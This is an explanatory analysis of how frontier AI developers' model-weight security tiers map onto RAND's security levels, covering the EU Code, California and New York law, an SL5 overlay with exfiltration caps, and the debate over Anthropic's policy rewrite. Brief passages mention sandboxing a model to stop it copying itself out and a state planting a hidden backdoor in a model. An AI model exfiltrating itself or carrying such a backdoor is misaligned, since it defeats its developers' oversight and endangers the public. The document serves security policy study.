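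The final Code lists types of attacker but, unlike SL3, doesn't specify how strong they are. "Non-state external threats" could mean a lone amateur or a crime syndicate with a million dollars, so two companies that both include them could build very different defences. A company isn't entirely free to assume the weaker attacker, because it also commits to keeping the overall risk from theft acceptable. But it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office would have to challenge them if they were too lax.

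The Code doesn't explicitly mention states, but they could still count as "expected" attackers, especially for a company that has said its models are likely to attract them. xAI's June 2026 framework adopts the term "Security Goal" and adds state-sponsored attackers to the list.

### The measures in the EU Code

The Code is more specific about controls than about attackers. An appendix lists security measures for unreleased weights. The measures apply until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so a model that customers can use but not download still counts as "unreleased". The table gives the RAND level at which a similar control first appears, though the matches are rough.

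| Purpose | Measures in the Code | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of copies | A register of every device and location that stores weights, and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | SL2 |
| Protect stored weights | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated security chip | SL2 |
| Control access through software | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output, and few people with any other kind of access | SL3 |
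| Deter and detect insiders | Background checks, training and periodic tests of employees' integrity | SL3 |
| Protect weights while the model runs | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | SL4 |

Because the measures range from SL2 to SL4, completing the list wouldn't show that a company had reached any one level. The list also doesn't require a second person to approve copying the weights, which is SL3's main obstacle to the bribed engineer. Under the Code, the company should have checked the engineer's background, and it should get an alert if the weights are copied to an unmanaged laptop, though the alert might come too late.

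The Code treats an AI model as a possible insider too. It calls for sandboxes to keep a model from copying itself out, and for checking training data for tampering. Google DeepMind's list for Security Level 2+ also includes both measures, as well as background checks. Google published that list nine months after the final Code, and it covers attackers similar to the two groups the Code explicitly names. The Code may well have influenced the level, which would help explain why Google added a level that RAND doesn't have.

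Companies can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change to the AI Office. They can also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. RAND reasons the same way about open-weight models. The Code doesn't specify whether the exemption covers a model that is worse than the best open one at most things but better at, say, virology.

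The number of companies the Code will cover is also uncertain. Under the AI Act, these rules presumptively apply to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies. When the Code was published, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

### California and New York

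Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for preventing people inside or outside the company from changing or transferring unreleased model weights without authorisation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is partly meant to satisfy this law.

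The duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that doesn't meet both conditions doesn't have to publish a framework, even if its model is as dangerous as a covered developer's. The clause doesn't apply to weights that the developer has already released.

SB 53 doesn't set a level of protection or name a class of attacker, so a company could satisfy the clause by describing basic controls and keeping to them. The law adds enforcement, since California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it. This makes existing promises more reliable, but it may also discourage precise new ones, because a promise to stop OC3 attackers is easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" security.

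New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the same idea, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it would have required large developers to describe protections that appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". That phrase comes closer to specifying an attacker's strength than anything in SB 53, though it doesn't define "sophisticated". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version largely follows California's text, which has no such phrase. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have a second regulator, but the standard for weight security will be no higher than California's.

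The rules also differ on when a developer must report a theft. A company that follows the EU Code has to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights. In California, theft of the weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and used it for research, the developer might have to report the theft to the AI Office but not to California.

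### What SOC 2 and the ISO standards certify

SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, a clause that METR quotes in the November 2025 version of its sample framework. This gives developers a legal reason to cite general security standards. They also have a commercial reason, because business customers often ask for proof of an outside audit before they hand over their data, and a recognised certificate saves each customer from doing its own audit.

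Developers mostly cite three standards, none of which deals specifically with model weights:

- SOC 2 comes from the American accountants' professional body. An accounting firm examines whether a company's controls meet a set of criteria for security and, if the company wishes, for privacy and other subjects. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a given date, whereas a Type II report, the kind xAI uses, also covers months of operation.
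- ISO 27001 certifies a system for managing information security. The company has to identify its risks, decide what to do about each one, put people in charge and keep checking the results. The standard includes 93 reference controls, but a company can leave out any that it can justify not needing.
- ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to the management of AI, including its effects on users and society. A company could do this very well and still guard its weights badly.

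None of these standards corresponds to a RAND level, because auditors don't assess which attackers a developer could stop. Suppose one developer considers the risk of a bribed engineer serious and requires a second person to approve any copying of weights, while another considers the risk small, records its reasons and accepts it. Both could earn an ISO 27001 certificate because both followed a sound process, but a gang that bribed an engineer could steal the weights much more easily from the second developer.

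A certificate also covers only the systems the company puts in scope. A SOC 2 report on a chatbot sold to businesses might not cover the research cluster that holds the company's next model. To check, a reader would have to see the report itself, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement.

The standards still provide useful evidence about the lower levels. RAND's SL1 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, and a clean SOC 2 Type II report suggests that such controls work in practice. But the report does not show that a company is protected from organised crime.

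### Turning SL5 into something an auditor can check

NIST 800-171, the standard xAI bases its security on, derives from NIST SP 800-53, a much larger catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compiled for federal agencies. The catalogue contains roughly a thousand controls, many with blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. An "overlay" fills in some of these blanks for a particular purpose and adds guidance.

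The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay for RAND's top level, SL5. Thiergart and five co-authors wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The first version, dated March 2026 and published in May, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip designs.

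The design puts everything on a network with no outside connection. The machines that work directly with the weights sit in small isolated areas of that network called "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. A bribed engineer could not operate on the weights alone, because any operation needs two authorised people, at least one of them with the company's highest internal clearance.

Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", shows how the overlay works. NIST's own text requires the organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission and to test this at a frequency it chooses, but gives almost no method. The overlay adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave. The cap should be low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales", even if nobody notices the attempt. Each organisation works out its own figure from the size of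 its model and the attackers it expects.

Take the four-terabyte model from the Anthropic example, where a cap of 5 megabytes per second delayed the thief by about nine days. That is too short here, because OC5 attackers can spend years on one operation and the overlay assumes that detection may fail. If the company wants the theft to take at least two years (an invented target), the cap has to be about 63 kilobytes per second:

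4,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 63,000,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At about 5 kilobytes for a 750-word answer, the cap allows 12 answers a second. A company couldn't serve millions of customers this way, but it might be able to run a research programme. The overlay suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

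An auditor could check much of this by confirming that the hardware is on every outgoing connection and trying to push data through faster than the cap allows. This is a big improvement on asking whether a system "could plausibly" stop a superpower. But the overlay doesn't specify an acceptable time scale or how often to run the test. A company that chose two weeks instead of two years could pass the same audit with a cap about 50 times higher.

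Other controls are harder to audit because no one knows how to implement them fully. The overlay requires companies to screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt their models, but according to the overlay, the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that a company screens its data without learning whether the screening would stop an attacker. The task force also doubts that private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

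The standard targets SL5, which limits its immediate use. Google and Anthropic recommend SL4 for their most dangerous research capabilities, and no developer has promised to reach SL5. SL3 and SL4 would matter sooner but have no comparable overlay. A developer could adopt individual controls from the standard, and the cap on outgoing data is an obvious candidate because Anthropic already uses a version of it.

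### Secrets that are not weights

Capping data transfer at 63 kilobytes per second would delay the theft of a large model by two years, but a page of notes on how to train a better one would get through in less than a tenth of a second. RAND calls such know-how "algorithmic insights". In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate set of five levels for protecting it, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts.

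Better algorithms have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, so algorithmic secrets are valuable. A thief needs computers, data and skilled staff to use a stolen training method, but can then apply it to every later model, while stolen weights provide a single model that can be used straight away. Algorithmic secrets are therefore most attractive to states and rival companies, and much less attractive to a small group that wants help with a weapon.

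The insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. They apply in addition to the weight levels, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A company can choose different levels for the two, and might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

The defences differ because insights are so hard to confine. From SL2 upwards, RAND keeps weights off laptops. Researchers can't do their jobs without having insights on their laptops, in their messages and in their heads. RAND's experts worried most about people, including employees who let something slip at a conference. The main defence is therefore to make sure that few people know the whole secret:

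| Level | How the company divides up its secrets | Other new measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Training in discretion, and exit procedures for people who leave |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Monitoring for insiders, and no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Limits on foreign travel and remote work, and review of social media posts |
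| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Work only at approved sites, possibly with living quarters there |

ISL1 adds only a few measures to SL1. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the upper ones, mainly over whether the extra security justified the burden. That burden is greater than for weights at the same level. A company can keep weights in an enclave and let its staff go home, but at ISL5 it has to restrict the staff as well. Strict compartments are also designed to prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

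Developers' tiers mostly leave these secrets out, though G42's third level covers key algorithms as well as weights. The omission matters most for the thresholds on automated AI research, because stolen training methods could help a thief build better models much as a stolen model could. A company could fully meet its tier for weights without making its training methods any harder to steal.

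## How do the developers' tiers line up with the RAND levels?

Google DeepMind recommends a RAND level, or an adapted one, for each of its thresholds for misuse and AI research. For most other developers, readers have to infer the nearest level from the policy's wording. This takes some care because each RAND level has both a goal and a list of controls, and a policy can match one but not the other.

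### A method in four steps

These steps give the nearest RAND level for a tier:

1. Match the attackers. Find the RAND class that best fits the attackers the tier covers. RAND (2024) treats the names of its classes, such as "cybercrime syndicates", as examples only, so the people, time and money behind an operation matter more than the label.
2. Compare the controls. Developers rarely publish a complete list, so look first for the measures that matter most at each level. At SL3, for example, these include a copy-resistant interface to the weights and a second independent layer of security.
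3. Subtract the exclusions. If the policy excludes an attacker who belongs to the class found in step 1, the tier doesn't reach that level.
4. Take the lowest result.

The last step is needed because RAND's levels build on each other. A tier that stops crime syndicates but not insiders hasn't reached SL3, however good its other defences are. This can make a tier look weaker than it is, because RAND has no half levels. RAND describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, so it helps to list which parts of the next level a tier already meets.

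### Working through ASL-3

ASL-3 corresponds to SL3 if the tiers are compared by the attackers they cover. The attackers ASL-3 covers are almost the same as those in RAND's definition: world-renowned criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. ASL-3 also covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but this doesn't raise it to SL4, because Anthropic excludes states that specifically target the company.

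The controls also come close to SL3. RAND's SL3 list includes two-party approval, as well as decoys and attack exercises by outside experts, both of which Anthropic planned to use. Anthropic's cap on outgoing data resembles an SL4 measure, though RAND calls for hardware to enforce the cap. The weakest match is the copy-resistant interface, because some of Anthropic's staff probably still worked without one in February 2026. Anthropic isn't bound to use most of these controls.

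ASL-3's exclusions lower the RAND level it matches. ASL-3 doesn't cover the insiders best placed to steal the weights, while RAND calls reducing the risk from insiders a key goal of SL3. Excluding these insiders may also weaken ASL-3 against outsiders. If the exclusion applies to an engineer the ten-person gang has bribed, ASL-3 doesn't cover one of the gang's most promising ways to get the weights, even though the gang itself is in scope.

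Anthropic excludes about ten non-state groups with a state's resources from ASL-3, but this matters less at SL3. RAND says a developer at SL3 must assume some attackers have zero-days, and ASL-3 still covers an ordinary gang that has one.

The lowest result is therefore SL2, but ASL-3 is more fairly described as SL2 with most of SL3's protection against outsiders. It also covers some insiders, whereas SL2 covers none. The footnote Anthropic used until May 2025 would have passed the third step, because the state-backed insiders it excluded fit OC4 better than OC3.

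### ASL-3 compared with Security Level 2+

Google's Security Level 2+ also falls between SL2 and SL3, but it has different gaps.

| Attacker | ASL-3 | Security Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Crime groups and corporate spies | Covered | Covered, as "well-resourced non-state external actors" |
| Staff without access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Staff with such access | Excluded | Covered |
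| The ten or so non-state groups with a state's resources | Excluded if they can build new attacks using zero-days | Not excluded |
| States using broad, untargeted techniques | Covered | Not mentioned |
| States that target the developer | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Security Level 2+ covers more of the attackers in OC3 because Google doesn't exclude any insiders. That is a substantial advantage, since RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also singles out the added protection from insiders as especially valuable.

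Anthropic promises more about the attackers that ASL-3 covers. It aims to be "highly protected" against most of their attempts, while Google says only that its extra measures are designed to address the risks. Anthropic also has ASL-3 in place, but Google only recommends 2+ and can accept less for its own models.

A developer worried about insiders would do better to combine Google's scope with Anthropic's two-party approval, which isn't among Google's example measures for 2+.

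### Why OpenAI's scores range from 0 to 67 per cent

Analysts scored OpenAI's weight security at 66.7, 40, 10 and 0 per cent in comparisons published in 2025. The scores differ so much because the analysts measured different things.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed publicly about promises they made to the US government in 2023. Weight security had the lowest average score of all the promises, at 22.9 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest for weight security, with 66.7 per cent each. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, both say they have a secure research environment and a protocol for controlling access. The study acknowledges that disclosing everything about security could undermine it, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak protection.

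The 40 and 10 per cent figures come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In it, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion asks whether a framework defines the level of security a model needs, which is close to the first step of the mapping. G42 scored 90 per cent, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 75, and OpenAI scored 10 because it doesn't say what level would be enough.

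OpenAI's 40 per cent is for the measures themselves, which correspond to the second step. Amazon came first with 74 per cent because it wrote nearly three pages on its infrastructure. Microsoft scored 49, Anthropic 40, Meta 10 and xAI 0. These scores reflect how much detail a company commits to in writing, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the measures are any good. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's first place.

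On AI Lab Watch, his scorecard of AI companies, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) assessed whether companies were preparing to protect their weights and code by the time AI greatly speeds up research. His standard was equivalent to SL5, because the protection had to work even against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent, Anthropic 3 per cent, and the other five companies, including OpenAI, zero. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

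In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checks 12 frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and quotes the relevant passages, but doesn't give scores. OpenAI, Cohere and G42 all count as having measures for weight security, despite their very different aims. METR reproduces the RAND levels that Google recommends but doesn't assign any itself. Its quotations are a good starting point for the four steps, but several of the frameworks have changed since.

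### Where analysts' matches diverge

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, did use RAND levels to judge four companies. The article treats SL3 as the right level for the models of August 2025, because criminals could steal the weights and publish them. It then considers whether each company's statements about its security were believable:

- Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against organised crime and corporate spies would be adequate if true, which puts the claim at about SL3. However, Stein-Perlman called the exclusion of insiders dubious.
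- OpenAI was probably slightly above SL2. This was a guess, since OpenAI had said nothing substantive.
- Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 was credible, but SL2 wasn't enough for its models.
- xAI's claim at the time, that it could stop a motivated non-state thief, was very implausible.

On ASL-3, this assessment agrees with the mapping except on the exclusions. Stein-Perlman argues that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because many outsiders can hack an insider. That is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's actual security, but it is less persuasive as a reading of the policy, because a criminal who hijacks an engineer's account is still an outsider whom Anthropic's standard covers.

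Analysts also disagree about which RAND level matches ASL-4, which Anthropic never wrote. Stein-Perlman likened it to SL5, while GovAI's review of the 2026 rewrite equated it with SL4. They differ first on which attackers ASL-4 was meant to stop, since Anthropic said only that it would protect against "state-level adversaries", which could mean a state's standard operations (OC4) or its top-priority ones (OC5).

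SaferAI's score of 75 per cent for Meta is hard to reconcile with the four-step mapping, which gives Meta no level. SaferAI gave credit for limits on access that Meta has since removed from its table of requirements. Even in 2025, Meta didn't say how capable an attacker those limits should stop, so the mapping's first step can't be applied.

### All the developers compared

Microsoft's tier for high-risk models comes closer to SL3 than ASL-3 does, because it doesn't exclude insiders with access to the weights from the threats it covers. However, its sample controls don't include an interface that resists copying.

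The attackers xAI aims to stop correspond to SL4 or higher, but its controls support a lower rating. xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, which is on RAND's SL3 list, but the few protections it describes don't include a copy-resistant interface or a second independent layer. Amazon describes controls that range from SL2 to SL4, including confidential computing, but doesn't say which attackers they should stop.

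In the table, "inferred" means that the level comes from applying the four steps to the policy's wording. For G42 and Magic, the level reflects only their stated goals.

| Developer | Highest tier defined | Nearest RAND level | Who made the match | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | SL2, with much of SL3 | Inferred | Excluded if they target Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | SL4, for full automation of AI research | SL4 | Developer | Covered only at SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
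| OpenAI | High | Slightly above SL2 | Analyst (Stein-Perlman's guess about its actual security) | Neither named nor excluded |
| Meta | Critical | None | Inferred | Neither named nor excluded |
| xAI | One standard for all models | Below SL3 | Inferred | Named among the attackers its measures are designed against |
| Microsoft | High risk | Close to SL3 | Inferred | Neither named nor excluded |
| Amazon | Extra measures at a threshold, not specified | Unclear | Inferred | Neither named nor excluded |
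| G42 | Level 4 | SL4 or SL5 | Inferred | Covered from level 2 |
| Magic | One set of measures | SL3, later SL4 or higher | Inferred, though Magic drew on RAND's report | To be covered "eventually" |
| NVIDIA | Restricted access for frontier models | None | Inferred | Neither named nor excluded |
| Cohere | Core controls for all models | About SL2 | Inferred | Neither named nor excluded |
| Naver | None for weights | None | No match possible | Not mentioned |

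The table leaves out the leading Chinese developers, which had no published tiers to match in late 2025.

Anthropic would move up to SL4 if the table counted its recommendations to the industry. The table counts Google's recommendations but not Anthropic's because Google defines SL4 as one of its own security levels, although it can accept a lower level, while Anthropic keeps its recommendation separate from its plan for its own models.

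### Limits of the comparison

RAND expects its preliminary benchmarks to need corrections, so the RAND level nearest to a developer's tier could change even if the developer's policy doesn't. If RAND decided that a cap on outgoing data belonged at SL3 instead of SL4, every developer without a cap would be further from SL3.

A single level can also hide differences within a company. RAND considered five settings in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, use by its own staff, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. A developer might keep its commercial model at SL3 but a research copy of it at SL2, in which case a thief would target the research copy.

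RAND's 2024 levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They don't cover preventing an intruder from altering a model, so Google's checks on training data don't give Security Level 2+ a higher RAND level, and Anthropic's inference verification doesn't give ASL-3 one.

A written tier also doesn't show what a company has built. In 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, but no company had said so publicly. A developer with a vague policy may have better security than one with a precise policy, and a developer may not keep a precise promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an example from outside security: xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

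Two developers can also use the same level for different models. Suppose a model could replace a scarce expert in developing a new biological weapon as damaging as COVID-19, but couldn't speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends SL4 for such a model and plans to protect it with at least ASL-3 security. Google has only one critical threshold for weapons, so it would recommend Security Level 2+. OpenAI and Microsoft would probably class the model as Critical, a tier for which neither has published a full security standard. Anthropic and Google agree on SL4 only once a model can automate AI research.

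## Why do the commitments stop short of state attackers?

RAND designed its top two levels to stop governments, but hardly any developer has promised to reach either. Anthropic does not commit to stopping states that target it, and both Anthropic and Google recommend SL4 to the industry without committing to reach it alone. Developers and their defenders argue that nobody can yet keep out the most capable states, that strong security at one company does little if a thief can take a rival's model instead, and that security this strict would slow research too much. These reasons don't all apply to the same level.

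### What RAND called impossible

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to carry out all the SL5 measures. Nevo similarly judges in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

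These statements concern SL5, so they don't show that SL4 is impossible. The difference matters because states carry out far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones. However, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement of version 3, *responsible scaling policy v3*, applies RAND's remark to "state-level actors" in general, which would rule out SL4 as well.

Anthropic's claim of August 2026 goes further than RAND's. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could currently stop states with new zero-day attacks, and a state can use such an attack without a top-priority operation. But "currently" leaves open whether developers lack the knowledge, the time or the will.

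Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, mostly blames time and priorities. Writing in a personal capacity in February 2026, he said Anthropic's leaders thought models could well cross the old ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He saw only two plausible ways to protect weights from state-backed programmes by then. Anthropic could pause development, perhaps for years, or it could put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. His argument implies that a company could protect its weights from states if it were willing to accept such a delay.

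Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2024 that a competent company could reach even SL5 with a big effort. Cutting the machines off from all outside networks is a simple idea and should work if the company accepts that it can no longer offer the model to the public. He also doubted that the government would help much more than former government specialists the company could hire.

Oliver Habryka is more pessimistic. He points out that attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades, and that practically no large IT project has ever been able to keep states out. But he makes an exception for a company that takes very drastic action, which is close to what Greenblatt has in mind. So the two mainly disagree about whether any company would take such action.

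### The cost to research

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published a personal checklist in 2024 of what the company would have to do before AI became broadly superhuman. He described ASL-4 security as defence against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, and as roughly the most Anthropic could do without heavily interfering with its research and products. He expected the level above to involve measures, such as isolated networks, that would severely restrict what most of Anthropic's researchers could do.

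By 2026, Karnofsky considered even the ASL-4 goals far from achievable in the time available. He thought that, in the near term, keeping out the best-resourced states was incompatible with developing AI at high speed. That may be true, but outsiders have little evidence to judge it by because neither Google nor Anthropic has published figures for the cost.

Greenblatt agreed that SL5 would be a heavy burden, especially for a company that had to build it in a hurry. But he expected commercial use to shrink anyway once models could greatly accelerate research, because governments would start to treat them as a national security matter. However, OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, less than four weeks after warning that it might be one. This is the only similar case so far, and it is evidence against his prediction, though it concerns cyber attacks rather than research.

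### Karnofsky's case for version 3

Anthropic's main argument for version 3 is that developers face a collective action problem. If Anthropic stops to build better defences while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, agrees that Anthropic shouldn't commit to pausing alone. But he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies would all be better off slowing down together but don't because none can trust the rest. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

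He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting. He argues that there is a wide grey zone between the point where a developer can no longer show that a model is safe and the point where it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Nine months later, after much work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

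Much of Karnofsky's defence concerns how the old promise affected work inside Anthropic. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and he credits the ASL-3 goal on jailbreaks with getting many busy teams to cooperate on something they would otherwise have neglected. The ASL-3 security goal was less clear. Some staff thought it required stopping even skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it didn't require this, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard even without its cap on outgoing data.

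The ASL-4 goals were so far off that they gave teams little practical guidance. Teams could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline was distant. The promise also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they found that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop, so it had a strong interest in finding that the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

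This is a good argument, and it applies to any company that judges its own models and bears the consequences of its verdict. But Anthropic removed the pressure by removing the penalty for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, when it could have kept the penalty and let someone independent decide. Karnofsky would probably reply that no suitable outside body existed. He wants outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but he considers them too experimental to require before models become far more capable.

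Karnofsky has also changed his mind about how much to prioritize protecting model weights. He still thinks it is extremely important, but he now worries that the focus on weights, and on the data cap in particular, drew effort away from dull improvements that protect against many threats at once. The broad hardening work that Anthropic began in April 2026 fits this view. It should also make attacks by states harder, because states don't always need exotic methods.

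### A promise that nobody could keep

Habryka had predicted the change for years, telling people that Anthropic couldn't keep state hackers out and would rewrite the ASL-4 standard before having to meet it. He says Anthropic employees dismissed this, suggested that he didn't understand security, and told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to him, some also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't stop attacks by states.

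Most of these conversations were private, but some evidence is public. In 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the security requirements alone could trigger one. When Habryka quoted this in 2026, Hubinger replied that he had been accurately describing what the policy said. He added that such policies were always supposed to lead to regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

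Habryka thinks the promise also misled people about the race with China to build powerful AI. When he told people who thought it vital to win that China would just steal the weights, they pointed to Anthropic's commitment as evidence that a developer could prevent this. If he is right, a promise that Anthropic was never likely to keep made racing look like a better strategy than it was.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its word. He still counts this as a broken promise, because people relied on the promise when they made important decisions. He also argues that Anthropic should stop calling anything in the policy a commitment, since it has shown that it will change the terms when they become too burdensome.

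In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomes the new text's mention of SL4 but notes that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe, which implies that its own weaker plan is insufficient. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has made a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and thezvi points out that a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake.

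GovAI's review, in which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund give their own views, is more favourable. They started out rather negative and became more positive as they studied the details. They think the collective-action problem is real, and they compare three things Anthropic could have done when it reached a threshold without the required safeguards:

- It could have paused and fallen behind.
- It could have kept the promise on paper and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding.
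- It could drop the promise openly and explain why, which is what it did and what they prefer.

The old promise was already conditional because it had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic widened it a year later. GovAI's reviewers observe that under version 3, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless.

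They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. And they think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the goals in its Roadmap. Promises like these would especially suit security against states, because a company can commit staff and money to a problem without promising to solve it.

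These critics disagree about how much trust Anthropic should lose, but none of them thinks it should have paused merely because it once said it would.

### Does the collective-action argument cover theft?

Anthropic makes its argument mostly about pausing, and it fits pausing well, because rivals would build an equally dangerous model a little later anyway.

Theft is different because it also gives away the lead. Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier because it fears what would happen if less careful developers got there first. If a state stole Anthropic's best model and gave it to one of those developers, that developer would catch up at once, and Anthropic would have gained little by refusing to slow down.

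As an invented example, suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of everyone else, and building SL4 would shorten that lead by six months. A state has a 60 per cent chance of stealing the model under the current defences and a 10 per cent chance at SL4, and a theft would eliminate the developer's lead over that state. If the developer does not build SL4, its expected lead over the state is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 months. If it does, its expected lead is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 months, so building SL4 is slightly better even for a company that cares only about staying ahead. If the chance of theft under the current defences were 50 per cent, not building SL4 would be better, with an expected lead of 6 months.

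The example leaves out considerations on both sides. A slower developer loses ground to all its rivals, while a theft helps only the thief and those the thief shares with. The thief also gets only one model, not the staff and methods to build the next, and needs enough computers to run it. But a thief can do harm without joining the race, for instance by using the model for cyber attacks or posting it online.

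Collective action is a much better excuse when several developers have equally capable models, because a thief can target the one with the worst security. In the earlier example of five such developers, one company's improvement barely changes the chance that someone steals a model of that capability. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference. It comes closest to requiring SL4 when Anthropic has a clear lead, but only for models that can automate research.

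Even a developer with no competitors would spend less on security than would be best for society because, as Nevo points out, an AI company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. For example, if a foreign government planted a hidden backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. An agreement among developers wouldn't fix this unless it also made them pay for the harm to others.

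### Is SL4 enough?

Habryka thought Anthropic had promised too much, but Greenblatt thought it was aiming too low. In a 2024 reply to Bowman's checklist, Greenblatt argued that developers need at least SL5 once AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. He said that if powerful AI was coming soon, extreme security at that point was the most important thing to work on.

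Under Bowman's plan, a model that could replace any remote worker, including AI researchers, would probably need ASL-4 security. Defending against top-priority attacks by the most advanced states would be a task for later, when such models were already in use. Greenblatt, who took ASL-4 to mean roughly SL4, objected that the models would start accelerating AI research before the stronger protection was ready.

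Greenblatt thought SL5 would soon be too weak. Once AI could speed up research on weapons, cyber attacks or AI more than tenfold, a state might put more resources into stealing it than any state has put into such an operation before. He proposed SL5 at the start and something stronger within a year. He admitted that this was a compromise and that the remaining risk would probably still be unacceptable. He suggested that a stricter policy might aim for a less than 5 per cent chance that anyone steals the key models.

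Greenblatt seems right about the level of security needed for a model that could do the work of a leading AI laboratory. Bowman himself expected the weights to become one of the most sought-after resources in history, and a state would presumably mount an OC5 operation to steal them. If so, the rough SL4 that Anthropic now recommends for such models can only be a starting point.

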